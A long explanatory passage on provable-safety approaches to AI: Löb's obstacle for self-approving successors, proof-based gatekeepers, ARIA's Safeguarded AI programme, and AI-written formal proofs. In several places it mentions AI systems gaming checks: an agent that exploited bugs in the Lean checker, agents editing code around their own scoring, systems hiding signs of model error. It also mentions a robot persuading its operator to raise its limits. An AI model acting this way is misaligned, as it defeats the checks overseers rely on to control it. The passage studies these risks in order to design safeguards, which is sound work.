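In Omohundro's plan, the present system helps design its successor and proves that the successor is safe. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical problem with such plans in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They showed that a system that acts only on what it can prove may be unable to approve a successor that follows the same rule, however careful the successor is. "Tiling" refers to properties that repeat from one version of a system to the next, like the pattern on a tiled floor.

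### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a theoretical machine that certifies its own successors. It has one program that deals with the world, for example by playing chess, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, its utility function (including the cost of computing) and whatever it knows about its surroundings. The searcher tries out possible rewrites until it proves that making one of them now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

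The value of leaving the program as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the chess robot has found a rewrite that would bring its expected total to 1,050 wins, but continuing the search would probably lead to one that brings it to 1,100, even allowing for the time spent searching. The theorem required for the first rewrite is then false, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite it makes is the best available, relative to its axioms and resources.

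The machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". For Omohundro's purposes, another difficulty is that the machine has to prove only that a rewrite is useful, not that it is safe. If its utility function counts only chess wins, it could accept a rewrite that makes it better at robbery.

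The hardest rewrite to justify is one that replaces the proof searcher, because the machine would need a reason to rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

### Löb's theorem

The obvious reason would be that whatever the new searcher proves is true. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this a formal system can prove about itself. Let $T$ be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\varphi$ be any statement. Write $T\vdash\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the statement, inside $T$, that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is

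$$\text{if }\;T\vdash\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\;\text{ then }\;T\vdash\varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can also prove $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove this for every statement, as one might expect of a trustworthy system, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and so could also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a statement $\psi$ that refers to itself and means "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$.

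1. Any proof of $\psi$ gives $T$ what $\psi$ means, $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. By checking that proof, $T$ also gets $\Box\psi$, and the two together give $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
2. Combining this with the assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$.
3. That is exactly what $\psi$ means, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$. By checking the proof, it gets $\Box\psi$.
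4. From $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

### The Löbian obstacle

Each of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic agents pursues a goal $G$ rather than maximising utility. It takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves the statement $\varphi_b$, "if the agent does $b$, then $G$ holds". For a cautious chess robot, $G$ might be that nobody comes to harm.

Suppose this robot considers switching on a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. It would like to argue as follows:

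1. The successor does $b$ only if $T$ proves $\varphi_b$. The robot can establish this from the successor's program.
2. So if the successor does $b$, then $\Box\varphi_b$ is true.
3. If $T$ proves $\varphi_b$, then $\varphi_b$ is true.
4. So whatever the successor does, nobody comes to harm.

The argument fails at step 3. The robot needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi_b\rightarrow\varphi_b$ for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can do this only for actions that it can already prove harmless, so the argument can fail even if the successor has no fault. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that even before the change, the agent cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

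The robot could try to prove $\varphi_b$ separately for each action, but then it would have to work out in advance everything the successor might do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a theory that doesn't require this, because a robot that could predict every move of a better chess player would already play just as well. Under what they called the Vingean principle, the robot has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses its actions.

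Weaver distinguishes approving one judgment from approving every judgment another agent might make. If the successor submits its proof of $\varphi_b$ before acting, the robot can check the proof itself and accept $\varphi_b$. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. But the robot cannot give the successor general permission to act on proofs that nobody else will check.

### Chains of weaker systems

One way around the obstacle is to have each generation reason in a slightly weaker system than the one before. The system $T_1$ consists of the original system, $T_0$, plus the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every statement $\varphi$. The system $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. A robot that reasons in $T_3$ can then complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in $T_2$.

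| Generation | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T_3$ | $T_2$ |
| Second | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Third | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Fourth | $T_0$ | None, by this argument |

"Weaker" refers only to what the system can prove. The third robot can still have faster hardware and play better chess than the first. The extra axioms don't introduce errors, because if everything $T_0$ proves is true, then everything $T_1$ and each higher-numbered system proves is also true. But the chain ends, and starting at $T_{1000000}$ only postpones this. A robot could start with a system that contains the axioms of every $T_n$ and choose later how many generations it wants, but after it chooses, each new generation leaves one fewer remaining.

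Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented two constructions without a countdown. According to Weaver, each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next, and the agents' power to prove things never falls below a set level. One, known as parametric polymorphism, was Benja Fallenstein's idea. All its agents use the same system, which contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. If a successor proves something about $\kappa$, its parent may conclude the same thing only about $\kappa-1$.

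Suppose each robot has to prove that nobody will come to harm for $\kappa$ steps. When its successor has proved this, the robot may conclude that the successor is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. The robot can directly check its own step of switching the successor on, which brings the total back to $\kappa$. The guarantee does not shrink with each successor because $\kappa$ is never given a value, but each guarantee covers only an unspecified, finite number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that their methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should choose when it has to reason with probabilities.

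A commenter on the forum post *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that the robot prove only that its successor will act on nothing but proofs of safety in $T$ and will build only machines with the same restriction. This leaves out step 3, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The commenter wondered whether this was too restrictive, since no later machine could improve its basic logic. Weaver similarly considered limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about tiling research, also preferred to assume a "fixed meta level", under which the rest of the AI could still become very powerful.

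### How much of this applies to scaffolding

Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what the obstacle means for scaffolding. The answers below are inferences from their texts and depend on what the present system has to prove.

If a successor may use at most 1,000 units of energy, the present system has to prove that the gatekeeper program never grants more than that. The proof goes step by step through the successor's code and a model of its hardware. It doesn't depend on whether anything the successor believes or proves is true, so it never uses the statement $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. It would work even if the successor reasoned in a stronger formal system than its designer.

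The early limits in the 2011 slides from Self-Aware Systems are all of this kind. Each concerns what the program does, whatever its reasons.

The obstacle could matter at a later stage, if people let a robot in a town do anything it can prove harmless, because its safety would then depend on its theorems being true. But people, not the present system, decide whether to switch the successor on. If they are convinced that everything $T$ proves is true, they can supply step 3 themselves, in effect reasoning in $T_1$, and that one judgment would cover every stage that uses $T$. The obstacle returns if people let the systems approve successors on their own, as the Gödel machine does, or if people approve successors without really checking them.

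The number of stages also matters. A plan with 20 successors can start at $T_{20}$. If each successor also rewrites itself 1,000 times and justifies each rewrite by the same argument, the chain needs about 20,000 levels, but $T_{20000}$ takes hardly any longer to define than $T_{20}$. Omohundro didn't specify a starting level, but his builders could choose a high one. Only unlimited self-improvement is certain to exhaust the chain.

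The obstacle therefore does not affect the early stages of scaffolding and looks manageable in the later ones. An inaccurate model of the world is a more serious threat, and no choice of logic removes it. Hibbard argued that agents that act on proofs must assume prior probabilities for what they will observe and for whether their memories are reliable. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, he thought that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

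### Probabilities instead of proofs

Some later work showed that the obstacle appears in more than one formalism. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences that refer to themselves, and offered two weaker logics that avoid this. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem still holds.

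*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that bounded version to show that the theorem can also produce trust. It considers a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of the program both find the proof and cooperate. This works because finding the proof makes each copy cooperate, which makes the claim true. The method doesn't carry over to proving that an action is harmless, because finding such a proof doesn't make the action harmless.

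Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025), but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Showing this first requires knowing how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Before calculating the billionth digit of π, for example, a machine might reasonably give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. The method treats such probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. It adjusts the prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking a limited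 amount. It also works well when a system reasons about its own beliefs, which is where proof-based systems get stuck.

Logical induction is a theory of belief, however, so it doesn't explain how an agent should decide whether to approve a successor. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that the method doesn't support a suitable version of updateless decision theory, the decision rule they want to use. An agent that follows this rule does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. It should therefore have less need to rewrite itself than an ordinary maximiser, which sometimes has a reason to change itself, for instance to ensure that it will carry out a threat even when doing so would harm it.

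The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* concerns an agent that chooses all its responses at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, any plan that involves self-modification has an equivalent plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result is correct but not very informative, because such an agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

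An agent that decides one step at a time can earn less than it could by planning ahead, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. In one example, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns an 80% probability to having pressed red the first time, pressing red now has an expected value of \$4 and pressing green only \$2, so it presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn more.

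Demski and colleagues prove that a step-by-step agent has no such reason under several assumptions that rule out problems like this. The agent needs to know only that it will choose by the same rule later, not what it will do. But each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent has to judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this judgment to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe the theorems as sketches, and the version for agents with limited computing power is still a conjecture.

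Even a finished theorem of this kind would show only that the agent keeps the properties it starts with. Omohundro's argument predicts that a chess robot will never want to change its goal, which is desirable only if the goal is safe.

### Automatic gates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any automatic test for successors, whether or not it uses proofs. They consider a "gate", a program that always answers whether a proposed update is an improvement, and show that no gate can be right about every possible update. For any gate, one can build a successor that uses a copy of the gate to test itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that makes random choices also can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update.

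A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad one, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. For scaffolding, missing a good successor is better than accepting a bad one. It loses capability and time, though it also adds to the pressure on owners to accept something less than a proof. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, because a person's judgment need not follow any fixed program.

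Both guarantees hold again if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed amount of time. A successor that ran the gate inside itself would exceed the time limit and fail. But the gate then measures only what happens within that limit, so the score can rise while the system gets worse. In a version of Moser and colleagues' example with ten tasks, the first system solves all ten correctly but too slowly to score. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting occasionally with a longer limit. A proof that every successor stays within the same energy budget avoids this problem because it doesn't measure progress by a score.

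Existing self-improving systems rely mostly on tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that rewrite their own code, a design descended from Schmidhuber's. The developers score each new agent on a set of tasks and keep a growing archive of agents to build on.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a design closer to the fixed meta level. Its agent writes mathematical proofs and can change the code around its own scoring, so a program that the agent cannot change ignores its reports of success and rechecks every proof against the original statement, using a trusted copy of the proof assistant Lean. The program also rejects commands that would let the agent substitute an unrelated theorem for the one it was asked to prove.

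## The provable-safety programmes that followed

A proof checker that the AI can't change is also central to the plan in *Provably safe systems*, which Omohundro wrote with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They would let AI write programs and prove them safe, but not write the checker. They trace their approach to talks by Tegmark in 2018 and Omohundro in 2023, and to *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, the paper in which Omohundro compared scaffolding to a stone arch.

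### Programs that carry their proofs

The plan builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Proof checkers can be short; one for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted secure hardware to restrict what computer chips could run. They extended the idea to drones and DNA synthesisers through "provable contracts", in which the hardware checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are programs that blockchains execute automatically. Omohundro had connected cryptocurrency with AI safety years earlier. Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, an overview from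 about 2015, presents cryptography and cryptocurrency as parts of an infrastructure that scaffolding could use.

If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design program, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety. Hardware that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys, much as Omohundro's "energy encryption" made stolen energy useless. However, an attacker could then disable a device just by tampering with it.

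A "meta-contract" governs changes to other contracts and partly closes a gap in Omohundro's early limits. The chess robot could stay within its "specified resources" by persuading its operator to double its energy budget. A meta-contract could require a vote before anyone changes the budget. Tegmark and Omohundro were wary of giving small groups dangerous powers, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Fifty voters are harder to corrupt than one operator, but a proof that they voted would not show that they understood the question.

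Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the programs in use would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code met its specification. The network might write the code itself, or a second AI might extract it by examining the network from the inside. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to complete it. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that an AI able to put all its knowledge into code might already have to be a general AI, in which case the method could arrive too late. Omohundro had faced the same circularity in 2011, when he needed AI to make AI safe.

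They call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since real computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about $10^{301}$ possible states, far too many to check one by one. A system with no known safety proof may therefore be safe, although nobody can guarantee it. The argument better supports the claim that proof is the only way to guarantee safety than the claim that it is the only way to control AGI.

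### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought several plans of this kind together. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors, as were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
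- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Suppose the chess robot has a mechanical arm and plays on a real board against visitors, whose hands it could injure. The specification might be that the moving arm strikes a hand in at most 1 game in 10,000 (all numbers here are invented). In the world model, a visitor's hand can move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. The arm moves at up to 0.5 metres a second and stops within 0.1 seconds of an alarm, which sounds when a sensor detects a hand within 25 centimetres. The sensor misses a hand in at most 1 arm movement in 10 million, and a game takes at most 100 arm movements.

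The verifier can now calculate that the arm and the hand together cover at most $0.1\times(2+0.5)=0.25$ metres while the arm is stopping, so the arm can strike a hand while moving only if the sensor has missed it. Over 100 movements, the chance of that is at most $100\times10^{-7}$, or 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what the specification allows. The robot can choose its moves with any neural network, however hard to interpret, as long as the network can't override the stop.

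The proof covers every hand movement up to the speed limit, so it also doesn't need to predict what the visitor will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach to human behaviour more generally, because a model that predicted it accurately would itself amount to a general AI.

They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system proved safe in the model should stay safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million for each arm movement, the model could fail in about 1 game in 10,000. Adding the sensor risk brings the total to 1.1 in 10,000, so the robot no longer meets its specification. About nine-tenths of that total comes from possible errors in the model. People have to estimate $\varepsilon$ because no theorem gives its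 value.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would give if it worked. The table shows the lowest and highest ranks on each scale and where the chess arm would probably fall.

| Part | Lowest level | Highest level | Chess arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world | 3: experts have audited the whole model |
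| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3: a hand-written rule for one limited property |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 10: the proof fits in a paragraph |

Ordinary testing reaches only the lower levels of the verifier scale. Levels 4 and 5 use automated tools that search for inputs that make the system fail. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input only if they ran for ever. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much it has not covered when it stops.

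Omohundro's early limits on hardware and energy would sit near level 3 for specifications, and the utility functions he eventually hoped to reach would be near level 7. But Dalrymple and colleagues don't present the levels as stages to complete in order. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of its social surroundings.

The closest counterpart to Omohundro's first system, S1, is their proposed AI for finding proofs. It would interact only with a formal theorem prover, learn only mathematics and computer science, and do nothing except add to a library of proved facts. People could use it to verify systems with much more freedom.

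One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, even if they are unstated. They also argue that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate models are possible. This last argument is insufficient, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the attacker might choose.

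### ARIA's gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the first author, was also directing a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build such a system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep another AI within agreed limits.

In the plan, advanced AI models first help experts describe the relevant part of the world and write specifications, while people audit every change. Other models then search for a proof that an AI system meets the specification. Training adapts the system until the search succeeds, and a verified checker confirms the proof before anyone deploys the system. The aim was to show this working in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

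One sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. This quantifies part of Asimov's First Law but leaves out harm through inaction, so a chess robot that watched its opponent choke without helping would meet the specification.

One possible design, which Dalrymple took from earlier work on machine control, improves on an automatic shutdown. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller would still be very likely to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over immediately, because the check before the previous action showed that it would very likely succeed from that point. A robot carrying someone downstairs would take a step only if it could still put the person down safely afterwards.

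Dalrymple also addressed the problem of rivals who ignore the limits, using a simple game between two developers. Both score 0 if there is an accident, and a developer who wins the race with unrestricted AI and no accident scores 1. Unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6% for the safe design, but the safe design captures only about 17% of the economic value for ten years. The table gives one developer's expected score.

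| Own choice | The other builds safely | The other builds unrestricted AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build safely | **0.66** | 0.08 |
| Build unrestricted AI | 0.51 | **0.28** |

If each developer expects the other to build safely, neither gains by switching to unrestricted AI, but if each expects the other to race, both race. An agreement to build safely could therefore hold without anyone enforcing it, which Omohundro's plan had not offered. Whether it holds depends heavily on the chance of an accident. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer gains by switching once that chance falls below about one in three, so a developer who thinks the risk is 10% would have good reason to break the agreement.

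### What became of the programme

The programme began with work on modelling languages and proof tools. In April 2025, nine British research teams were developing methods for the programme's applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning.

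ARIA never awarded the £18 million, because it stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He expected that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop, and that the competition would most likely have no winner.

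ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, such as power grids. It had wanted to show that people could deploy powerful AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not release high-risk models openly, but ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, rewrote the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went into tools that help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and the programme turned first to cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was putting £22 million into eight projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a continuing call for more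 teams, which will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The change of plan also shifted most of the work from proving limits on an AI system, as the gatekeeper was meant to do, to trying to prove that other software can withstand attack. In Omohundro's terms, the programme has moved from limiting S1 to building the trusted infrastructure around it. This infrastructure helps against AI systems that nobody has limited, whereas the gatekeeper could help against a system only if its owner adopted it. The change also illustrates the weakness of a slow, careful plan, since general AI progress overtook the machine-learning part before ARIA had chosen anyone to do it.

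### What the later plans kept, dropped and added

The table compares Omohundro's texts of 2012 to 2014 with the later plans, taking ARIA's in its original form.

| Feature | Omohundro | Tegmark and Omohundro | Dalrymple and colleagues | Dalrymple for ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof relative to a formal model | Yes | Yes | Yes, or another quantitative guarantee | Yes |
| If conditions leave the model | Shut down | Detect tampering and erase keys | Shut down or switch to a backup | Switch to a backup |
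| AI's part in verification | Prove successors safe | Write code and proofs | Find proofs, help with models and specifications | Same |
| Making the system want its limits | Yes, as well as proof | No | Optional | No |
| Deciding what society wants | Early AI models values and governance | People design contracts, with AI help | People deliberate about risk | Same |
| Neural networks in use | No special treatment | Generally not | Allowed | Central |
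| Acceptable risk | Strict limits on probability for physical systems | Numerical limits as a research goal | Numerical limits in the specification | Same |
| A series of freer successors | Central | No | No | No |

The most important idea the later programmes dropped is probably the demand that a system "want" to obey its constraints. Tegmark and Omohundro thought people could check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it was aligned with human values. They were right about the proof, but checking it doesn't address Omohundro's warning that a system with a reason to break its limits would exploit errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system and disable it at signs that the model is inaccurate, but such a system also has a reason to hide those signs. They also mention specifications that give an AI no incentive to influence the outside world, which would address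 the motive directly. Ammann also lists the alignment and reliability of the AI models as an open question, since the value of their help depends on both.

The later plans still addressed some social questions. Tegmark and Omohundro called for "enormous work in the social design of contracts", and ARIA sought proposals from social scientists on how people should choose specifications. But the plans left out Omohundro's idea that early AI systems would model human values and compare possible forms of government. Leaving that work to people is slower, but it avoids the danger that a limited system with bad goals will shape the laws for its successors.

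Quantified risk was only partly new, because Omohundro had already written that physical systems allow only probabilistic guarantees. The later plans let society choose the acceptable level of risk and put it in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A chess robot can fully meet a requirement to keep injuries below 1 in 10,000 games, but not a goal of winning as many games as possible, because it could always win more.

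They also hoped to make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. Thorough testing costs money for every new system, but developers could reuse specifications and proof tools, so each later system would cost less to verify. Omohundro had accepted that safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones, and cheaper verification would narrow that gap without closing it.

The links between these works are clear in some places and absent in others. Tegmark and Omohundro name Omohundro's 2013 paper as a source for their plan. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, name that plan as a central example of their approach but cite nothing earlier by Omohundro. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues as further reading.

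ARIA's original plan appeared three months before that joint paper, and none of the plan's 58 references is by Omohundro or Tegmark. Its first area of work was called "Scaffolding", but this meant modelling languages and proof software, not a series of AI systems, and Ammann later renamed it "Tooling". Dalrymple and colleagues trace their collaboration to the UK's Bletchley summit on AI, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple saw how similar their separate agendas were. Omohundro's work therefore contributed to one of several lines of thought that were combined in 2024.

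### Stages without proofs

None of the later plans kept the series of successor systems, each somewhat freer than the last. Developers could also keep the stages without the proofs and rely on other safeguards between one system and the next.

One simple law would require developers to test each much stronger model for 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The delay would come at the point where Omohundro wanted a proof that the successor was safe. Over 20 stages, it would add about 4.9 years.

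A plan that requires a proof may be delayed indefinitely. A waiting period ends on schedule, even if the testers do not understand the model by then, and is useful only if people can find the important dangers in that time and act on them.

Another rule would set a series of capability limits and let companies pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This would give the stages a definite size, which Omohundro never did.

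But it needs a measure of capability, and any single score would leave something out. Companies would have a reason to improve their models in ways the score missed, so one of them could stay below a limit while building the kind of system the limit was meant to delay. Omohundro's early limits avoid this problem because they restrict a system's hardware, energy and self-improvement without measuring its intelligence.

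Companies that agreed to either rule would still need to know whether their rivals were following it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that proof certificates could help parties who don't trust one another, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant chips could go further and block programs that broke the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro also noted that control over the supply of AI chips could limit the rate of progress. Both the certificates and the compliant chips would need a formal specification of the agreement, far more precise than a phrase such as "adequate safeguards".

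## What machine-written proofs can now guarantee

Omohundro's scaffolding and the plans that followed it all relied on AI to write most of the proofs, because hand-written proofs like seL4's take years. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Tegmark's co-author, evidently Omohundro, expected AI to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026 and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The date was about right for mathematics, but the safety plans need proofs about programs and machines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

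### Turning crash tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for a common job, such as reading a file format.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for these libraries, each with a small entry-point program that passes the input on. Claude had to prove that the compiled entry-point program $P$ behaves properly on every input $x$ under 64 megabytes:

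$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x|<64\text{ MB}\;\Rightarrow\;P(x)\text{ exits normally}\bigr)$$

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors such as writing past the end of a list, and failures of the checks programmers build into their code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved normal exit for 239 entry points in a few weeks. The small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

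If the chess robot uses one of these libraries to read saved games, the theorem guarantees, within the limits of the model, that no malformed file can crash the entry-point program or corrupt its memory. It doesn't guarantee that the library reads the games correctly. The theorem might also hold for a version that ignored every file and returned an empty board. It covers only the parts of the library that the entry point uses.

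If a program has a bug that makes it crash, no valid proof can show that it never crashes, and the failed attempt can lead to the bug. The Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026) reported that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a program first, the theorem applies only to the patched version, and anyone running the old one is still exposed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of the targets Claude couldn't prove.

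The table compares the project with the hand-written proof of seL4.

| | seL4, 2009 | Claude's no-crash proofs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One kernel | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Theorem | The code always follows its full specification | The program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB |
| Level | C source code | Compiled machine code |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
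| Time | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The comparison exaggerates the gain, because proving that a program never crashes is easier than proving that it does everything it should. But Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published specification, which is a proof of the harder kind.

At the density of the seL4 proof, 180 million lines would fill about three million printed pages, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. This is close to true for a careless AI, but not for one that looks for bugs in the checker, as the OpenAI agent did with Lean.

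### Success rates on a fixed set of problems

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often that year's AI models succeeded on problems somebody else had chosen, which a project that publishes its successes doesn't show. "Vericoding" means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has more than 12,000 problems, which makes it the largest for code so far according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Each model received a file with gaps where the code and the proof belonged. The researchers then sent back the verifier's error messages and allowed a fixed number of repair attempts, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

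Counting a problem as solved if at least one model solved it, the models solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proof steps automatically, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5, the best single model on Verus, solved 30.9% of the problems in it. A builder can run several models and keep whichever answer the checker accepts, so the combined figures are the relevant ones.

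The researchers attributed the lower Verus score partly to machine-level details such as number overflow, which let the chess robot in the earlier example exceed its energy budget. They thought Lean scored lowest mainly because the models had trained more on mathematical proofs than on proofs about code. On an older and easier test, which asks only for the missing proof hints in 782 Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Claude's October 2026 results in Rocq suggest that Lean's 26.8% is badly out of date, since both are proof assistants built for detailed proofs.

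### Proofs about machine code

Claude worked on compiled programs rather than source code. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this removes the need to trust the compiler or to model every programming language separately. It also partly answers Thompson's compiler attack, since a proof about the compiled login program applies to the program with its hidden password included. But somebody still has to prove the right theorem, because a program with a back door can satisfy a no-crash theorem as long as it lets the stranger in without crashing.

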